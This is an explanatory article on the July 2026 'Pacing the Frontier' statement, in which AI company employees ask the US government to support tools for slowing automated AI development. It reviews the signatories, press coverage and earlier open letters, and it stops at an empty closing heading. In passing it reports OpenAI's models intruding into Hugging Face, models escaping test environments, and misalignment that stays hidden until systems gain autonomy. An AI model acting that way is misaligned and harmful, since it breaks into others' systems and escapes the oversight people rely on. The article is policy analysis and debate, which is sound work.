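# The Pacing the Frontier statement: AI company employees ask for the means to slow AI development

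## What does the Pacing the Frontier statement say?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a public statement by employees of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems. It was published on July 28, 2026, and is about 150 words long. The signatories make one request, which is that the US government support "an international effort" to create technical and governance tools that could let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,100 people had signed by that evening. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but most were researchers, engineers and other staff with no public profile.

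The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development to be ready before anyone needs it, but by signing they did not ask for a slowdown itself. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a post in which Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, explained why he signed. Ball does not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown will become necessary, but he thinks that having no plan for carrying one out "would be negligent".

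### The terms

The signatories could be brief because their colleagues share a vocabulary that most outsiders do not.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. *Automated AI research* means AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems. This is a matter of degree, and some of it already happens. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic (the stage that produces the base models behind Claude), wrote that every month the models take over more of the infrastructure work, the code optimization and the design and analysis of experiments. His comment is one of the 70 that akrolsmir (2026) copied from the site on the first day for *Pacing the Frontier*.

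If that process goes far enough, the result is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, possibly faster each time. The statement does not use that phrase, though the signatories plainly have it in mind. It also does not use the word *misalignment*, which means a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that such a difference may stay hidden until a system has more autonomy or ability. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety at Google, said in his comment that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

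Misalignment is a limited problem in a system that only answers questions, but a misaligned system that designs its own successor could pass the fault on, or make it worse, so quickly that people would have little chance to notice. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand recursive self-improvement to a system that "isn't clearly aligned".

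In the statement's title, *pacing* means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance. A *pause* is a temporary halt to a defined kind of development, such as training more capable models. One signatory, Teddy Lee of Anthropic, compared pacing to a speed limit on a road that stays open to traffic. But sufficiently slow development would be hard to tell from a pause, and the signatories do not say how slow the pace might get.

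### Clause by clause

The signatories say that AI could help bring about "a dramatically better future", but that this isn't guaranteed. They are writing because the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They attribute this belief to the companies, although many signatories do this research themselves. They concede that it is hard to predict how much faster AI would then improve, but they see "a real risk" that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". They don't mention any particular weapon or accident.

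From this they conclude that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They do not say that the world does need the time, or even the option. They list three uses for the time: dealing with emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Individual comments are more specific. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on human oversight of AI, wants time for research on oversight methods, a problem he considers tractable but unsolved. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that societies have spent longer than anyone can remember building laws to govern human intelligence, and that it would be good to spend "any time at all" doing the same for artificial intelligence.

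The signatories then write that every company and every country faces "intense competitive pressure" against slowing "that acceleration" on its own. Slowing an acceleration is less than slowing progress, since a driver who eases off the accelerator a little may still be gaining speed. Read literally, the clause would fit a world in which AI progress still sped up every year, but by less than competition would otherwise cause.

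In the next, broader sentence, the signatories say that the world today has no tools for pacing "frontier-wide progress". Any company can slow its own work by training fewer models, but no one has a way to slow all the leading developers together, with each confident that the others are complying. Some of the missing tools are technical, such as methods for an outsider to check what a company is training. The rest are governance tools, namely agreements and bodies with the authority to apply them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI described the combination as the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" and added that the world may never have to use it.

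The request begins by referring to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The signatories do not identify this work, but in July 2026 it was most likely the US government's own. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to top models. Nolan describes two months in which the Trump administration held back some frontier systems and allowed the release of others, with few rules and little transparency. Mowshowitz reads the clause as a pitch to the White House, meant to present the new request as a continuation of existing policy. That seems right, and it explains why the request mentions current work before future tools.

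Monitoring releases is poorly suited to tracking automated AI research, though. A release happens when a company offers a finished model to customers, while automated research happens earlier, inside the company, on models the public may never see. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wrote in his comment that rules that apply only to public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny, and "slow access without slowing the frontier". If the signatories want to build on release monitoring, they would have to extend it far into the companies' internal work.

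The statement's wording limits its request to the US government in three ways. The government would "support" the effort, which need not mean leading it, the effort would be international, and it would produce tools with no commitment to use them. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, defended the lack of a commitment. She considers deliberate pacing a heavy-handed measure that could do more harm than good if badly designed, which is why she wants careful work on it to start now. Building the capacity, she wrote, is "not the same as deciding when, or whether, to use it".

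The statement is less clear about what the tools would act on. It refers to an acceleration, to frontier-wide progress and to "the frontier of automated AI development", which are different things. The third could mean only the work that AI systems do on their own successors, or it could mean frontier AI as a whole, on the assumption that automation will soon drive all of it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed while doubting that automated AI research is "the right or only thing" for the government to learn to pace. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, wrote that the idea of an ability to pace needs "much more clarity". Both objections are fair, and someone drafting a law from this text would first have to decide what the tools should act on.

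### What the signatories left out

The statement's omissions seem as deliberate as its wording. It does not call for a slowdown now, or name an event, a test result or a level of capability at which anyone should start using the tools. It proposes no mechanism, such as a treaty, a limit on computing power or a new agency, and sets no deadline. It does not name China, although several signatories brought it up in their comments, and Ball thinks an arrangement between the US and China alone would be enough to begin with.

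The statement also places no obligation on the companies, and all its requests are addressed to the US government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and the first listed signatory, added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, "even before the USG gets involved".

The statement does not mention extinction or any incident, not even the intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Both subjects come up only in the comments, which employees made in a personal capacity. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the intrusion "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

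According to Mowshowitz's summary, Tim Fist complained that the statement does not specify what form an intervention would take and contains no evidence about risk or speed that would convince a lawmaker. Mowshowitz agrees that both are absent but thinks including either would have been a serious mistake. He is probably right about the form of intervention, because choosing one would have lost the support of everyone who preferred another. The lack of evidence is harder to excuse in a letter to a government, although a document this short had little room for it.

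Amodei has since proposed some specifics in two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the second contains five principles for legislation, including outside evaluators with employee-like access to the companies and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These are one signatory's proposals from months later, so signing the statement in July did not imply agreement with them.

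### How the press reported it

The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development if necessary, but several outlets reported a different request. A CNN wire story, published by ABC7 as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), began by saying that top staff had urged the government "to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development" so that safety could catch up, though its second paragraph quoted the actual request. The headline of Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* makes the same mistake, but the line beneath it correctly refers to tools to slow development "if necessary". The OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, also has a wrong title but an accurate summary. Washenko (2026), in *AI company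 employees petition US government for regulation*, instead reported a request for regulation, which the signatories did not make, though their request may lead to regulation.

Other newsrooms made the distinction in their headlines, as in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter "is not a call to stop".

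The signatories did not specify what should trigger a slowdown, but even some of the more careful coverage adds a trigger. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes tools for slowing development "if AI begins advancing beyond human control", and *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework to manage pace* has a similar condition, about future systems outstripping existing safety measures. Both are reasonable guesses at what the signatories would want, but the choice of trigger is likely to be among the most disputed questions if governments ever take up the request.

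It is understandable that people read the statement as a call for a slowdown, because a good number of signatories want one and said so next to their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, does not consider the current pace dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult, and signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That is too strong as a description of all of them, given what Gao and Clyde wrote. The signatories all support the request as written, but a headline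 saying they want a slowdown attributes to Hadfield and Sawyer a position they were careful not to take.

### Who wrote it

Reuters reported on July 28 that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that they helped organize it. It remains unclear which individuals wrote the first draft or ran the website. Someone was curating the list of signatories. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon joked that he had signed under his real name, but that the "PTF people" thought the pseudonym was cooler.

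Bloomberg was the first to report that the letter was circulating, according to Stan. Its report came out on July 28, the day the site went public. By that evening the list had 1,134 names from rival companies. The text had presumably circulated inside those companies beforehand, but it is unclear for how long.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on Capitol Hill on July 29 that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. He also said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development as models grow more powerful. Anthropic influenced the wording too, though only indirectly. Its research on recursive self-improvement, published in June, argued, in Nolan's summary, that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace such an acceleration, which is very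 nearly the sentence the employees signed a month later. Both companies endorsed the statement after it was released.

The statement was a somewhat unusual employees' letter. Staff often write open letters to press their own management, but this one made its demand of a third party, and at least one company's management helped with the phrasing. None of this makes the signatures less sincere, and many of the comments are blunter than a company would normally approve for publication. But it does affect how to read the mild wording, which had to suit more than a thousand individuals and also be something OpenAI could publicly support.

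### Was the wording too weak?

The most detailed criticism of the wording came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. He reviewed the text phrase by phrase and judged it decent "by the standards of 2024" but an understatement. Mowshowitz, who endorses the statement and shares much of Soares's alarm, published the critique with his own replies.

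Soares first criticizes the opening line, which says a better future is "not guaranteed". He says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he argues, the authorities would close it at once, and no one would be impressed by a joint statement that opened with the prospect of better commutes. Mowshowitz concedes this point, and he too found the line the softest in the text. He resists the next complaint, that "to realize AI's potential" presents a hazard as a gift that needs some care, though he would have preferred "potential upside".

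Soares and Mowshowitz disagree about the phrase "emerging risks". Soares suspects that the public will take it to mean present troubles, such as models breaking out of test environments, while signatories privately mean machines that permanently escape control and displace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends it because it lets people support the same step without first agreeing on how bad things are. Soares also considers security measures and oversight useless once recursive self-improvement is properly under way. Mowshowitz similarly answers that they are necessary but not sufficient, and that the argument over sufficiency can come later.

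Soares suggested saying instead that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Since the sentence already contains "may need", he saw no reason to be timid about the rest. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with this version on the merits, but objects that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories. He defends the word "pace" on the same grounds. Soares calls it a weasel word, while Mowshowitz calls it a strong move because it separates the request from older campaigns for a pause or a shutdown. He thinks the text says as much as a letter can while still attracting this many important signatories.

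No one can check that claim directly, because nobody circulated the letter it describes. The comments lend it some support. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed with pride but wrote elsewhere that she is "not in favor of stopping". Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, gave what he called "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he is deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful. Hadfield and Sawyer would probably have hesitated as well. Soares's sentence could plausibly have kept those people and others like them from signing. The number of others is unknown, because only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories commented, and people with strong views are the most likely to comment.

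Even if Mowshowitz is right about the signatures, that does not fully answer Soares, who worries mainly about what readers take away. The limited evidence on this leans his way without settling the matter. The CNN story quoted the signatories' warning about systems beyond human understanding or control, but the only concrete danger it described was the escape of OpenAI's models. It did not mention that AI might displace or destroy humanity. One anonymous signatory from Anthropic, who wrote about conversations with politicians, reported that many people outside the companies still suspect the capabilities "might be marketing", while people inside debate whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". A politician who read only the 150-word statement would not learn of that debate.

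## Who signed it, and how representative are they?

The statement contains no evidence of its own, so its influence depends mostly on who signed it. The signers, about 1,300 people, are a small percentage of the staff at their companies, but they include many of the people who run the research.

### The count

The list had 1,134 entries on the evening of July 28. In the copy akrolsmir made that day for *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 entries are named and 267 read "Anonymous", followed by an employer. The counter on the statement's site, *Pacing the Frontier*, later reached 1,171. Mowshowitz gave the total as 1,224 on July 29, and Notebookcheck found 1,293 names on the morning of July 30. The latest exact figure available is 1,324, which Willison (2026) quoted from the site on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*.

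More than five in six of the people on the list on August 2 had signed by the first evening. The list gained about 90 names by the second day, 69 more by the third morning, and only 31 over the next three days. The organizers had probably collected most of the names privately before the site went public, and the heavy press coverage that followed added few.

It is unclear how the organizers checked that signatories worked where they said they did. Three prominent signatories, Dean Ball and Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, posted about signing, and Anthropic confirmed in a statement that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. A forged entry under a famous name would probably have been caught within a day. But no outsider can check the anonymous entries, which make up almost a quarter of the first-day list. A few named entries are almost as hard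 to trace, such as "Jun" at Google, "Winston" at Anthropic and the pseudonymous roon.

### The senior signatories

Anthropic's group was the most senior. Dario Amodei, who set out a more specific plan in September, signed with four other co-founders: Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer; Jack Clark, the head of public benefit; Chris Olah, who leads research into what happens inside AI models; and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain also signed. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, signed as head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent.

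The highest-ranking signatories at Google were Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, a vice president in charge of AI safety and alignment. Meta's were Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research who, according to The Decoder, is also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Edward Hughes and Tantum Collins, the chief scientist and chief executive of the London startup Inherent, also signed. Collins was the second chief executive on the first-day list, after Amodei.

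The people with the top scientific titles at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta AI all signed. Pachocki, Chen and Zhao are responsible for making models more capable, which makes it hard to dismiss the statement as a complaint from safety teams. They would also have to carry out any slowdown.

Notebookcheck later reported that Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had also signed. The site lists its best-known signatories first, but neither man was among the top 20 names when the total was 1,171. Neither is in akrolsmir's copy from July 28 either, so if they signed, they did so later.

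Sutskever seems likely to have signed, because Willison also names him. The evidence for Legg is weaker. Only Notebookcheck names him, and the same article credits Sutskever with a comment that Song wrote about two cybersecurity tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. The reporter could have misread a name as well, so Legg's signature is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Who is missing

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were not on the first-day list. Their absences mean different things because the three had taken different positions that month.

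Altman supports the request. Axios reports that he wants government, not any one company, to control both the tools and the decisions about using them. His company also endorsed the statement, so his own signature would have added little. On July 14, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Stephanie Chan, a Google signatory, named him in her comment as a leader who has publicly supported the ability to slow down.

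Zuckerberg's position is the hardest to reconcile with the list. On the day the statement came out, he published an essay that presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future run by a few companies and governments. His chief scientist, Zhao, signed the statement that same day and commented that AI is progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". The two views are compatible, since an advocate of wide access might still want the means to slow development, but Zuckerberg and Zhao were stressing different dangers.

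The most obvious absence among companies is xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer and now part of SpaceX, which had no one on the first-day list. Mowshowitz considers it the only conspicuous gap. The reason is not known. Musk had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, according to ABC7, so hostility to all oversight is not an obvious explanation. Perhaps the organizers had no contacts at xAI, or perhaps employees thought signing would hurt their careers.

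All but 18 of the first 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) or Meta (62). At most a handful worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop AI models. The list is therefore no guide to what employees of Chinese developers think, even though the signatories are asking for an international effort and some of those developers are close behind. Axios reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released that summer, reached frontier-level performance.

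### What share of employees signed?

The best-known estimate is by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces. On the evening of July 28, Trask searched the statement's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it. The table lists his figures beside the employer totals in akrolsmir's copy.

| Company | Signatories (Trask) | Employees on LinkedIn | Share | Signatories (akrolsmir's copy) |
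|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 533 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 330 |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 191 |
| Together | 1,095 | 26,259 | about 4% | 1,054 |

Searching the page for a company's name can overcount its signatories, because the search also finds the name in the comments, where several signatories mention their employers. The totals in akrolsmir's copy are slightly lower, partly because the list was still growing that evening, but they still give a combined share of 4 percent.

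The employee numbers are a bigger problem. LinkedIn's totals depend on what people put in their profiles, so they can include contractors and people who have left, and they miss anyone without a profile. The error could be large for OpenAI. One published figure for its 2026 workforce is 4,500, less than half of LinkedIn's number. With that figure, the company's share would be nearly 8 percent, much closer to Anthropic's.

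Trask's Google figure is flawed in a different way, because the 199 signatories come from all over Google while the 10,219 employees appear to be DeepMind's alone. Mowshowitz also reads the employee total that way. One signatory is a security executive for media and entertainment clients at Google Cloud. Most of the others gave only "Google" as their employer, so it is unclear how many work at DeepMind. If the LinkedIn total is right, fewer than 1.9 percent of DeepMind staff signed, and the share of Google's whole workforce is a small fraction of that.

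The percentage of all employees who signed is a poor measure of what AI researchers think, because these companies also employ many salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Some non-technical employees signed too, including account executives at Anthropic, an associate general counsel at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta. If, purely for illustration, half of Anthropic's staff did technical work and nearly all its signatories came from that half, almost a fifth of the technical staff would have signed.

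The real figure can't be worked out from the list because hundreds of signatories gave no job title, and hundreds more gave "Member of Technical Staff", a title that Anthropic and OpenAI use for many kinds of work. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people and that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names signed. The chief scientists and co-founders on the list make that very plausible.

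Trask's estimate also uses only first-day signatures, though the later ones do not change it much. Of the 1,324 people on the list by August 2, at least 80 worked at Meta or at companies outside Trask's count. Even if everyone else worked at the three companies he counted, the signers would make up 4.7 percent of those companies' combined employees.

A fair estimate is that about 4 percent of people at the three companies were willing to sign the statement, but even an exact count would be a poor measure of how many agree with it. People who did not sign may have disagreed, but they may also have disliked open letters, worried about a manager's reaction, or never received the text. Some people at Anthropic may have felt encouraged to sign because the chief executive's name was near the top, and the gap between Anthropic and Google could reflect this as well as any difference in belief. Employees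 also have financial interests in how fast the companies develop AI.

### The company endorsements

The signatures belong to individuals. The endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic came from the companies themselves, and they differ in emphasis.

OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other labs and the open-source community. Anthropic wrote "We support this petition" and pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic added in a comment to CNN, which ABC7 published, that the tools should include "the ability to slow it, so society can prepare". Neither company promised to change its own pace.

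Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google had not responded when the story ran. About 250 of their employees had signed by the first evening, including Dragan, Sekhon, Zhao and Song, but those signatures do not commit either company. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which does not mean that the rest of their employees agree with it. If anything, a signature from a Meta or Google employee is slightly stronger evidence of personal conviction than one from an OpenAI or Anthropic employee, because the signatory's employer had not endorsed the statement.

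### How far the signatories agree with each other

The signatories' personal comments range from wanting an option they may never use to wanting a slowdown soon. Ball's comment, about a plan in case one is needed, is near the cautious end. Nanda, who works on AI safety research, wrote that a change of pace may be needed and would be hard to coordinate, so having the option is "obviously good". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely but signed because the chance of catastrophic ones is still too high to ignore.

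Others are closer to wanting an actual slowdown. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, described safety teams sprinting every few months to prevent new risks, and expects that they will eventually meet problems that need more time. Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder to find. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

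Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, went further than almost anyone, writing that the world may soon urgently want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development". His argument for signing is still close to Ball's, because he calls it prudent to build the trust and infrastructure in advance. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described slowing down as necessary for survival.

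The signatories also disagree about what kind of intervention they want. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for binding regulation now, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines fears that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands, but he signed because he thinks a mechanism invented during a crisis is sure to be bad. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes slowing down to mean moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development.

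The signatories also disagree about China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the US to keep its lead and would accept a slowdown only if it were enforceable and gave no advantage to countries that stayed out. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, expects coordination between American companies to be fairly easy and considers an arms race with China the much larger threat. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, believes that China has shown a desire to cooperate on safety and that the US should take up the offer.

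These comments show which views exist among the signatories, but not how common each view is. Few signatories left a comment, and the rate varied by company. Roughly one in five of Meta's signatories commented, compared with at most one in twenty of Anthropic's, so Anthropic has almost half the signatures but a much smaller share of the comments.

### What the list shows about opinion inside the companies

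The list is evidence of agreement between AI companies, but not of consensus within any of them. Senior people at four competing developers chose to sign the same text. Nanda was glad of a "consensus across labs", and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. But even at Anthropic, about nine in ten of the employees on LinkedIn had not signed when Trask counted.

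Mowshowitz draws the stronger conclusion that the statement unmistakably shows that many employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. The claim about what they expect is reasonable, though the statement's wording is more guarded. "Terrified" fairly describes what Gao wrote, and perhaps what Carroll wrote, but it does not fit Kratzer, or Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who signed while judging the current pace safe.

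Some signatories had a purpose that does not require a representative sample. Schulman signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thinks coordination becomes possible once people in the US, China and the labs can all see that the others also think a slowdown is needed. A few hundred recognizable names at rival companies may be more useful for that purpose than a good opinion poll.

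A lawmaker can reasonably conclude from the list that wanting the option to slow down is a mainstream position among research leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that a substantial number of people at Google and Meta share it. The list doesn't show whether most employees agree, or how many would support using the option this year. Finding out would take an anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff at each company, with separate questions about having the tools to slow down and about using them.

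## How does it differ from earlier open letters about AI?

Some of the July 2026 signatories had signed earlier open letters about AI. Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed a 2024 letter demanding that AI companies let their employees criticize them in public. None of the earlier letters slowed AI development, though most had some smaller effect.

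### Letters that asked companies to act

The best-known earlier letter is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in late March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and its signatories called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of models stronger than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

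The 2023 letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no major lab paused or otherwise changed what it did. When Fortune (2023) covered the letter on March 29, it had more than 1,100 signatures, about as many as *Pacing the Frontier* had on its first day, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

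The letter did get the idea of a pause into the news and in front of officials. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) notes that, in the same week, an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its framework for AI ethics. The commission did not stop the releases. The letter also drew some false signatures, because someone shared it on social media before its planned release and pranksters added names. The institute's staff vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

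Shortly before the pause letter, OpenAI had written that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. The letter's signatories quoted this and replied, "That point is now." When OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* more than three years later, it again placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". OpenAI has accepted the principle of limiting the pace of development since before GPT-4, so its disagreement with the pause campaigners has largely been about timing.

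*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also made demands of AI companies, but much narrower ones. Its 13 signatories were current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know, and that confidentiality agreements keep employees from warning anyone outside. Quartz reported that OpenAI employees who refused to sign such agreements lost their equity in the company.

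The group asked for four commitments. Companies would not forbid or punish criticism about risks, and they would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization. They would also support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets, and they would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after every other route had failed.

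This letter had some success, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressure. OpenAI began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement terms in May 2024, after press reports but before the letter appeared. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law imposed part of what the group had asked companies to commit to. As far as is publicly known, no leading company adopted all four commitments as written.

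### Letters to the world at large

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released it on May 30, 2023, and confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. The list included Dawn Song, now at Meta, as a leading scholar of computer security.

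After the statement, it was hard to dismiss extinction as a fringe worry. Britain announced the first international summit on AI safety the week after it came out, though the statement was at most one of the reasons. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. The statement was weak in that signing it committed nobody to anything, and the three chief executives went on building larger models. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* contrasts it with the pause letter, which asked for restrictions and was signed by prominent researchers but, apart from Musk, no leaders of AI companies.

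The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a far more drastic request in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories were an unusual coalition. They included Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), as well as Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a papal advisor on AI (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

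The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by then, and the total later reached 134,015. The institute also commissioned a poll in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Within weeks, researchers had drafted an international agreement that would put such a prohibition into practice. But the signatories did not say who would decide that the conditions had been met or who would enforce the prohibition until then, and no country has enacted one.

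The most recent of the five came out two weeks before *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), four economists organized it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including 16 Nobel laureates. AP adds that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The signatories wrote that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it toward complementing people, as quoted in the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

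The economists' letter made mass job loss and sudden economic transformation respectable subjects for mainstream economics. It is too early to credit the letter with any particular policy. Its request is also so broad that almost any research grant or retraining program would count as a response, and no official is accountable for ignoring it.

| Letter | Date | Signatories | Addressee | Request | What followed |
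|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause | March 2023 | 31,810; researchers, executives and the public, mostly outside the leading labs | All AI labs, then governments | "Immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training beyond GPT-4 | Heavy press coverage; no major lab paused |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction | May 2023 | More than 350 at release; scientists and heads of three leading labs | Nobody in particular | Make reducing extinction risk "a global priority" | Political leaders took up the subject; signatories had no obligations |
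| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | June 2024 | 13; current and former lab employees, six of them anonymous | AI companies | Four commitments protecting employees who warn about risks | California protected whistleblowers in 2025; companies did not adopt the full list |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence | October 2025 | 134,015; scientists, public figures and the public | Nobody in particular | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold | A broad coalition and a draft agreement; no prohibition |
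| Stanford Digital Economy Lab, economy | July 2026 | More than 200 at release; economists and AI researchers | Economists, policymakers, technology leaders | Study transformative AI and build institutions to steer it | Too early to credit with any policy |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,324 by August 2; employees of AI companies | US government | Support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; no immediate slowdown requested |

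### What changed in 2026

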